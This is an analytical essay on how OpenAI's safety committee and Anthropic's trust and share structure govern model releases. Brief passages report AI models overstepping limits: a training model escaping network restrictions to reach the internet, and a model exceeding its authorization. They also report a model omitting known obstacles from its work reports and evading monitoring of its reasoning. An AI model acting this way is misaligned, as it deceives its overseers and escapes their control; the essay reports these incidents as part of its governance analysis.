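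By then another incident had interrupted training. On September 20 a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes a decision to stop much easier to carry out, but it does not determine who may make that decision or whether the SSC can give the order itself.

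OpenAI later cited the September pause as evidence of restraint. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and Brockman wrote in a November 30 essay that the pause came at "a real competitive cost". They also said OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. OpenAI describes the pauses as its own decisions, and no public record shows that the SSC ordered them. It is unclear what power the SSC has over training.

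### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization, and how it communicates back to the user". A model that exceeds its authority is both a safety problem and a poor product, so either managers or the SSC could have had grounds to stop the release.

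Public accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI as a whole. If managers made it on their own, it shows that they will sometimes give up a planned release for safety and quality reasons, but it is no evidence that the SSC can stop a release they want. If the committee asked for the delay, this would be the best example yet of it using its power, and OpenAI would have an obvious reason to say so.

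The decision probably cost OpenAI less than holding back GPT-6 Astra would have, because customers could already use Astra and OpenAI still released the smaller GPT-6.1 models, Sol and Terra. Even so, OpenAI might have lost customers to a rival's release while it worked on a replacement.

That replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, the day after California sued. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and the High level for biological and chemical risks. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model rated High for AI self-improvement. In one internal test, it ran its own code on a target in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in browser software, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In an outside firm's tests, no model broke into a fully protected target.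 OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on risky cybersecurity requests, even though this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

The system card also reports problems similar to those that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card's finding that the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. On most other tests of whether the models act as intended, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

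These results do not prove that OpenAI should have delayed the release. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra on both points, and its safeguards were stronger. But OpenAI had recently judged that one model's account of its own work was inadequate, then released another that was worse in one respect than the version already on sale. An independent committee would want to know what had changed, but the public does not know whether the SSC asked OpenAI about this.

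### Independence and capacity

Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board on September 9, 2026, six days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. He is a member of the SSC. He is also a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on technology.

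Christiano's views make him an unusual choice for a company about to sell more powerful models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these numbers expressed his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He said developers should slow down where necessary, but that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the board and OpenAI's leaders took the problem.

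Christiano adds technical knowledge to the committee and is plainly willing to consider delay, but he cannot stop a release alone. If all four members from 2024 still serve, the committee has five members, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman form a majority. Those three would also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be checking a business they help run. The overlap gives them a closer view of the company, but they may already have discussed a release as PBC directors, with revenue forecasts in front of them, before deciding whether to halt it.

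Some directors have other ties to OpenAI's business. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman held personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras when it signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, about two months after the restructuring agreements. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI presents as customers on its website. None of this shows that a director put private interests ahead of safety. D'Angelo's stake is the most relevant because he sat on the SSC and OpenAI's growth increases its demand for chips.

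The committee's capacity is at least as serious a concern as its independence. Its members are part-time directors. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to give away money. The foundation also had no chief executive. It can demand staff from the PBC, so its directors may be able to fix the shortage, if it is real. Employees on loan from the PBC would know its systems well, but they would probably go back to working for the managers whose work they had examined.

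Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial suggests that he saw the division of work differently from the attorneys general. Asked whether the nonprofit had employees working on AI safety research, he replied that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, so he did not deny the SSC's authority. But a committee that must decide whether OpenAI's safety research justifies a release needs people who can evaluate that research. One incident involved 70,000 messages and files, and part-time directors would need help even to identify the relevant ones.

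Commercial pressure on the committee is likely to grow. In December 2026 Brockman told employees that "our most important business metric will be top-line revenue", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He said the company would be guided by "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money received sooner. By that measure, delaying a release looks costly even if every customer eventually buys the model. Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that interfere with the mission and promised to keep prioritizing safeguards. But OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing in 2027, and its revenue was reportedly about 20% below its internal goal.

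### Employees and outside assessors

In 2023, OpenAI's directors learned about problems mainly from executives who spoke to them in confidence. Employees could similarly warn the SSC about problems that formal reports leave out, but they may now be more reluctant to raise concerns outside their usual chain of command. Around the start of October 2026, Common Dreams relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. A company spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

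Critics called the researchers whistleblowers. OpenAI did not identify the information or the organization, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers exposed a danger, broke a reasonable confidentiality rule, or both. Mowshowitz reports on thezvi that all three had been closely involved with the independent report that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote on the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about helping outside investigators. A complaint to the SSC would stay inside OpenAI, which makes it more important that staff know they can contact the committee and are safe when they do.

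OpenAI was meanwhile planning to give more outsiders access to its systems, and on September 12 Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations that would start work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access", which can include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies.

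The assignments are narrower than the September promise. Apollo's six-person team has four months to study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI runs on models after their main training. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce comes closest, since it and OpenAI hope to begin a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions.

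Limits on talking to employees may hinder outside assessors more than limits on data. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee cannot speak to them privately. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. In the Hugging Face case, staff had noticed something odd, and much of what outsiders would have needed to know was in their memories and messages.

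OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information in writing or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. These terms help protect Apollo's independence, but they leave OpenAI with considerable control over what its assessors can learn and publish, and the assessors have no power over a release. If their findings reach the SSC before a launch, they could give it technical evidence from outside the company's management.

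### The gradings and the missing mission report

Two watchdogs have graded OpenAI against the 2025 agreements, and their conclusions are less contradictory than OpenAI's and its critics' general statements suggest.

| Commitment | Not For Private Gain, September 2026 | *OpenAI Report Card*, one year after the agreements | OpenAI's account or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SSC can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant | The committee exists on paper, but its capacity is in doubt | Kolter testified to two formal delay requests and no pushback |
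| The PBC supplies the foundation with staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | OpenAI's record suggests the SSC may lack proper staff | Taylor described the foundation as a grantmaker and the PBC as ensuring safety |
| A second director serves only on the foundation's board | To be determined | Met the minimum, but not the intent | Christiano joined on September 9 |
| The PBC reports publicly on its mission every year | To be determined | No separate grade in its sections on governance and safety | No report found |

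The disagreement is mostly about whether having the power to halt releases is enough. Not For Private Gain gave its best grade on halting releases because of Kolter's testimony, but it doubts whether the committee has the people and information to know when to use that power. The *Report Card* is harsher, citing the breakup of four safety teams over about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own evidence is mostly actions by the company, such as the September pause, new monitoring systems and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. These show that OpenAI can respond to danger, but reveal little about what would happen if its managers and the SSC disagreed.

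The PBC's first annual report on its mission could have filled some of this gap. It should have appeared by about the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's website didn't list the report at the start of that month, and it appears not to have come out since.

Not For Private Gain had asked that the report cover when and why the SSC delayed models, what staff it has, and how it learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. It also wanted OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive a stock-market listing. Much of this could be published without revealing how a dangerous model works. OpenAI could clarify which decisions need the committee's approval by releasing just the relevant wording of its contract with the foundation.

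## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the 2026 stock-market listing

Two attorneys general can intervene in OpenAI's affairs because it began as a charity, but Anthropic has no charity above it. Its seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, and one of them, Dario Amodei, wrote most of the OpenAI Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. In 2021 they started a company that sold stock to investors in the usual way. Two years later they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the right to elect a growing share of the board.

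### The trust as its lawyers designed it

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its purpose matches the duty of the directors it elects, who run a public benefit corporation (PBC). Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on the trust's design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines profit with the responsible development of AI and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee may therefore give weight to revenue even on safety questions, on which OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission.

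The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which has almost no financial value. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) takes the details from Anthropic's charter. The trust started with one of five board seats. It would gain a second in May 2026 or when Anthropic had raised $5 billion, whichever came first, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion. When the board later grew to seven seats, the trust's share rose to four.

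The trust has room for five trustees. Anthropic chose the first group, and since then the serving trustees have chosen new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts only a year, so the trustees regularly reconsider one another. The first five were:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation;
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center;
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
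- Kanika Bahl, head of the development nonprofit Evidence Action;
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US.

By January 2026, Shah was the only original trustee left. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined later that year. Shah now chairs the trust. Christiano, the only AI safety researcher among the original trustees, sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, describes the LTBT as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support that description, though trustees without technical training could hire people who have it.

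Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding a plainly unreasonable expense. It must also give the trust advance notice of certain important board actions. Fried and Reiter put the notice period at five days and describe the actions as major transactions, a term that would not normally cover a model release. Notice gives the trustees time to object or replace directors, but they can't forbid the transaction. Fried and Reiter list a trust veto over changes to Anthropic's public benefit in one table, but in another they say the trust has none.

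Under the 2023 design, changes to the trust normally needed the trustees' consent, but a large enough majority of stockholders could make them without it. Morley and colleagues called this "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". Anthropic did not publish the size of the required majority, which was to grow as experience accumulated and the company's technology became more powerful.

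The company could also enforce the trust's terms in court, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. The designers mention no enforcer who represents the public. If the trustees neglected safety, those who could sue were mostly the investors whose financial influence the trust was supposed to limit.

### Doubts before the listing

In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the trust elected one of the five directors. Yet TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that Anthropic had by then raised $7 billion, more than either fundraising milestone required. The charter may not have counted money investors had promised but not yet paid. Still, anyone relying on the announced totals would have expected the trust to gain a board majority much sooner than it did.

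By April 2026 the trust had elected four of Anthropic's seven directors. Three came from outside the company: Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Jay Kreps; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so in a dispute between the trust and the founders, the trust's majority would have depended on a founder's vote.

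Even four votes might not have been enough. Fried and Reiter found that some board decisions could require either the consent of a director elected by preferred stockholders, who were mainly investors, or the votes of at least 61% of the directors. The trust's directors would have been one vote short of that threshold with four of seven seats (57%) or with three of five (60%), the majority planned in 2023. An unpublished agreement with investors listed the decisions covered, so outsiders could not tell whether the rule mattered for safety.

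The failsafe raised similar doubts because its details were secret. Outsiders knew that stockholders could end the trust, but not whether Amazon and Google, for instance, together held enough stock to do it.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 raised the opposite worry, that the trust might be too strong. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even with a majority of the board. This is true, but the board can dismiss a chief executive, and the trust elects most of the board. But when Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic consulted on the design, was asked whether a similar crisis could happen there, she answered, "Yes, I think we could."

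### Five classes of stock

Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026, that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. It published the full document, known as an S-1, in late October and amended it on November 2. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 after an offering at $83 a share. The Tech Portal valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion at that price, or $1.5 trillion if stock options and similar rights count as shares.

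The listing divided money and votes among five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Normally none | Yes |
| T | The LTBT, with one share | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
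| F | Founder LLC, with one share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

Class N stock generally becomes Class A when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares, but an unrelated buyer generally could. Each company's stake was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

Founder LLC's members are the seven co-founders. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four people can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders also own Class A stock, which carries about 1.6% of the total vote for each of them, or roughly 11% for the seven together, according to a second Financial Express article. If they all agree, the founders control about 61%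 of the vote on general matters.

Those matters include the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, these are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third whom Anthropic had not yet named in September. Moving Daniela Amodei out of a trust seat let the trust have four outside directors. But Mowshowitz warns that one of the four Class T seats is "trickier" than the others. With only three dependable seats, the trust would not have a majority.

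The founders' extra votes have no fixed end date. A founder leaves the LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying or selling too many shares, and can also lose the position for "cause". When two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain, a transition begins, after which Class F and Class E end together. This could take decades because successors count. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so stockholders could replace only about a third of it each year. This would mainly protect the directors outside the trust's control, because the trust already chooses the majority.

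Anthropic also planned for the loss of Class T, "to preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Someone else would then choose the directors, who would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

### When the trust's directors and the founders disagree

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model next week. All seven co-founders support the release, but the four directors elected by the trust want three more months of safety work.

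If the board votes four to three to wait, the managers must obey unless the charter or bylaws require a larger majority. If Dario Amodei refused, the same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive that day. He would keep his seat on the board because the Class F and Class A stockholders elect him.

The founders cannot vote the four directors out, because their 50.1% does not apply to Class T seats, and they already have the other three. They could try to enlarge the board, but the charter that Fried and Reiter read allowed new seats without the trust's consent only if the trust filled at least half of them. Adding two seats would still leave the trust with a majority, five to four instead of four to three. This rule probably survived the listing, since Anthropic would have had little reason to keep the trust's majority but drop the rule that protects it.

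The different powers of removal compare as follows:

| Who acts | Whom or what they can remove | Vote | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust's directors | The chief executive, but not from the board | Four of seven directors | A day |
| The trustees | Any of the trust's four directors | A decision of the trustees | Days |
| Founder LLC | Any of the other three directors | Four of seven founders, who then direct 50.1% | Days or weeks |
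| Founders and employees together | The trust's authority | A special vote that includes employees | Days to months |

How long the delay can last depends on the item in the last row. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the LTBT if the employees join them. Neither Financial Express nor NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports how large the combined majority must be or whether there is a waiting period.

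Ordinary Delaware procedure would not help the founders much, because the board has to propose a charter change before stockholders can vote on it, and the trust's directors could refuse. An override of the trust must therefore work without the board. If stockholders have to meet, Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice, and a listed company usually needs several weeks to prepare. If founders and employees can act by signing a document, the override could be done in days. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter against their board within three days of Altman's dismissal.

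The trust's directors can therefore be fairly sure of stopping next week's launch, but they can hold the model back for three months only if enough employees support them, or at least refuse to support the founders. They would need to persuade the staff in the first few days, which OpenAI's board failed to do in 2023.

The way Anthropic distributes Class E stock may help them. Employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity, so the people with the most votes on an override have given up the most personal gain from a high share price. They may also be the most committed to the mission. But a committed employee may believe humanity is safer if Anthropic stays ahead of its rivals, and a charity expecting Anthropic stock also gains when the price rises.

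The founders could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. If five of them left and no successors replaced them, Class F would begin to expire and the trust's legal position would improve. But the trust would then control a company that had lost most of its founders and perhaps many of its researchers. The trustees might give in to such a threat, as OpenAI's directors did.

A different conflict could arise if the trustees want a delay but the directors they chose side with the founders. The trustees can remove those directors without asking other stockholders, and under the charter from before the listing they apparently did not need a reason. They would have to find out about the model, agree among themselves and recruit replacements in time to delay the launch. Anthropic need not consent to the new directors, but the trustees would depend on the company for most of what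 they knew about the model's dangers.

### What $2 million of stock allows

The listing gave outside stockholders almost no power to win a vote, but it made it much easier for them to sue over how Anthropic's directors balance profit and purpose. Before November, plaintiffs needed 2% of the company's shares to bring such a suit. That would be about 265 million shares, worth $22 billion at the offer price. Fried and Reiter estimated that each co-founder held slightly less than 2%, so not even a co-founder could have sued alone.

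Since the listing, $2 million of stock has been enough to sue. At $83 a share, that is 24,097 shares, less than 0.0002% of the company. Stockholders can combine their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify. The required number of shares falls as the price rises, to 20,000 at $100 a share.

Many long-serving employees probably hold that much stock. One who believed the board had ignored a serious danger could now bring a claim that no employee could have afforded to bring before. An investment fund could also sue over a delay. Both would face the PBC statute's safe harbor, and neither could use this right to challenge the trustees' choice of directors. Under the 2023 design, the separate right to enforce the trust itself required holding a larger stake over time.

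### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Most critics of bodies like the LTBT expect them to do too little, because the trustees gain nothing from resisting investors and may want to stay on good terms with the people who run the company. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, accept this criticism but add that such trustees may also do too much. Since investors cannot replace them, and nobody can reward them for serving a vague purpose well, the trustees may hurt both investors and the purpose they are meant to serve.

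Their leading example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies created an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board tried to end the Israeli partner's sales by announcing, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the partner's license. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

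Fried and Reiter see a similar result at OpenAI. The directors who dismissed Altman nearly wiped out the investors and then lost their seats, and prominent safety-minded researchers later left. They call the danger of harming both sides "Ben & Jerry's risk", and think Anthropic faces less of it because a supermajority of investors could end the trust. They expect this "kill switch" to discourage trustees from acting unreasonably, and they expect investors to hesitate to use it if humanity were in danger.

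Fried and Reiter acknowledge that their evidence is limited to three companies, and Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. OpenAI is also a doubtful example of guardians who sacrificed too much profit for safety, because WilmerHale's review traced Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust in him, not to fear of his products. It is hard to tell from a few departures whether OpenAI became less safe afterward.

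The Ben & Jerry's case is stronger evidence. It shows that guardians with real legal power can provoke a response that harms their cause. An AI board could make the same mistake if it blocked a harmless model and gave founders and employees a reason to disable the trust before a dangerous model arrived.

The argument about the kill switch is weaker. Investors might leave the trust in place if everyone could see the danger, but a dispute over a release will usually concern test results that the public has not seen. The trust's directors would be asking investors to accept a large loss because of evidence they could not examine.

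The listing also made several points in the paper, which appeared in May 2026, out of date. Fried and Reiter expected the offering to dilute the founders' stakes and so weaken their ability to protect the trust from other investors. Instead, the founders received 50.1% of the general vote, which new shares cannot dilute. In Mowshowitz's account, the founders and employees now hold the power to overrule the trust, so outside investors can no longer count on being able to do so themselves. The new structure's seven seats do not include the director elected by preferred stockholders, which suggests that the 61% rule is gone too. The trust still has its four-to-three majority.

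These changes make the paper's comparison with OpenAI less useful to an investor. OpenAI's stockholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Anthropic's outside investors cannot remove any director alone, and the founders whose help they would need chose to give a trust the board's majority. Fried and Reiter's fear of guardians who answer to nobody now applies partly to Founder LLC, although its members also own stock worth about $20 billion each and lose money when Anthropic does. They have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, so a loss would affect their private wealth less.

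### The complaint from investors

Public investors control neither of the two main votes. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that their interests may differ from those of the LTBT and the founders. It also warned that the structure could make an unwanted takeover harder. Because the LTBT elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic uses this exemption to place Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. At most large listed companies, only independent directors sit on that committee.

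The Straits Times mentions Meta and Tesla as examples of what can go wrong when a leader ignores other investors. Anthropic divides the founders' power among seven people, which protects against one person's bad judgment but not against a mistake they share. The seven have worked together for years and presumably hold similar views on how fast to develop AI. Mowshowitz found that the S-1 plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up for safety. If he is right, and the filing reflects what the founders think and not only how they address investors, their control is a weaker safeguard than their reputation suggests.

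Morley and colleagues wrote their defense of the trust three years before the listing. They explained that the founders believe safety and commercial success go together, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. The trust therefore had to attract investors as well as restrain them. Short terms, consultation and the failsafe were meant to reassure investors while the trustees gained experience. Morley and colleagues called the trust a "modest experiment" and thought it should be possible to change something so new.

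That defense fits the 2023 structure better than the present one. In 2023, stockholders could correct the experiment without the trustees' consent. Now the founders and employees, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, have the main power to change the trust. But the trust was also a poor safeguard when Amazon and Google could have joined other investors to abolish it. The new structure protects it from those investors as long as the founders want to keep it.

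In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less for its stock. Anthropic then priced its shares at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 it had announced eight days earlier, and raised $81.3 billion from the public offering. This shows that founders can keep most of the votes and still raise tens of billions of dollars, though investors might have paid even more for a company with conventional governance.

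That money affects who can put pressure on the trust. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so an investor who threatened to withhold funding over a delayed model would have little leverage. Its suppliers have more, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Amazon and Google normally have no vote, but Anthropic rents much of its computing power from them and must pay for it whether or not it has a new model to sell.

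## Who decides on a model release at Anthropic

The four directors elected by Anthropic's trust can outvote the founders on a release, but only if they hear about it in time. Company law doesn't require managers to bring a release to the board. Anthropic's own rules are in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023 and rewritten in February 2026.

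### The route to a decision

From October 2024 until the rewrite, two executives decided on releases. Version 2 of the policy, which Anthropic (2024) published that October, laid down three steps:

1. Staff test the model and "compile a Capability Report", in which they assess whether it is safely below the policy's danger thresholds and recommend whether to deploy it.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination" about the thresholds and "decide any deployment-related issues".
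3. If the two decide to go ahead, they "share their decision" with the board and the trust "before moving forward".

If staff could not show that a model was below a threshold, they wrote a second report on its safeguards, and the same two executives decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

Sharing a decision with the board and the trust warns them but does not give them a vote. These steps included no minimum notice, so a message the day before a launch would have complied. The directors could still have stopped the launch, and the trust could have replaced any directors it had appointed who refused to act. The steps would at least have ensured that the trust knew about the launch, which its right to notice of major transactions does not.

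Version 3 shifted the focus from single models to the company's overall risk. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its deployed models and what it does about them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has sections on unreleased models, the review before the company uses a model internally, and Claude's critique of the risk assessment. Claude is Anthropic's AI model.

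In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust new rights over these reports, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log. The verbs in the two versions confer very different powers:

| Wording | Who holds the power or right | Version | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| "make the ultimate determination" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | 2 | They decide |
| "share their decision" | Board and trust, as recipients | 2 | They learn of it before the launch |
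| "request external review" | Trust | 3.2 | It can ask for outside experts to examine a Risk Report |
| "approve our selection of external reviewers" | Trust | 3.2 | It can reject an expert Anthropic has picked |
| "regular briefings" | Trust, as recipient | 3.2 | It can raise objections, if the briefing comes early enough |

The trust's new right of approval covers the people who review a report, not the release of a model. The right is still useful because Anthropic promises these reviewers a copy of the report with few or no redactions, and a company could choose lenient reviewers if it didn't need the trust's approval. But the review of a periodic report might not begin until customers already have the model.

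The board and the trust may have stronger powers over the most important steps. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that version 3.0 established "veto points" for senior executives, the board and the trust on big advances in capabilities. A veto would go well beyond the three steps of version 2. But Mowshowitz also writes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and "veto points" is his own summary. His post is therefore better evidence that directors and trustees take part in these decisions than that each of them can block one.

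Bad news can also reach the board through employees. Under the May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, they could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible violations, and complaints about that officer could go to a director. In February 2026 Anthropic widened the reporting channels and let staff make informal inquiries about possible violations. Informal inquiries suit the hardest cases, in which an employee has noticed something odd but doesn't know whether it breaks a rule. OpenAI's staff were in that position when they found their agents' message board. But the policy's rewrite also reduced what employees can report as a violation, because it turned several commitments into goals, which can't be violated.

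### The end of the pledge to pause

Under version 2, Anthropic could train and deploy a model above a danger threshold only with the required safeguards in place. If it could not implement them immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Since version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

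Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong claim that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that newer models were available before the results. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

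The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to act, but the US government was prioritizing competitiveness. The third reason was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it thought this would defeat the pledge's purpose.

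The third reason matters most, because keeping the pledge at higher levels of capability could have meant stopping for years while competitors continued. Uncertain test results made it harder to persuade governments and rivals, but they didn't prevent Anthropic from restraining itself. Version 2 already required executives to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless they could show that it was below it.

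Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Mowshowitz, in his first thezvi post on the rewrite, credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the pledge in practice. But he argues that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, and that breaking it makes it harder for AI labs to reach agreements with each other and with governments. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change from inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. Both may be right, because a company can have good reasons to withdraw a promise and still make its later promises less credible.

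In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress toward them. It also lists safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, without promising to meet them if others don't. Version 3.1 makes explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. A director who wants to delay a model may now have to persuade colleagues to wait even though a rival already sells something similar, instead of pointing to a rule as a director could in 2025.

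Anthropic's announcement doesn't name who approved the change. Under the previous version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them "in consultation with" the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the directors voted to end the pledge, and the trustees could advise them but not block the decision.

### Delays and pauses in 2026

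Anthropic did hold back models after the rewrite. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, and later extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. Boards can easily overlook limited access when they think of a release as a yes-or-no question. Limited access lets a company earn something from a model and learn how people use it, while keeping it from most of those who might misuse it.

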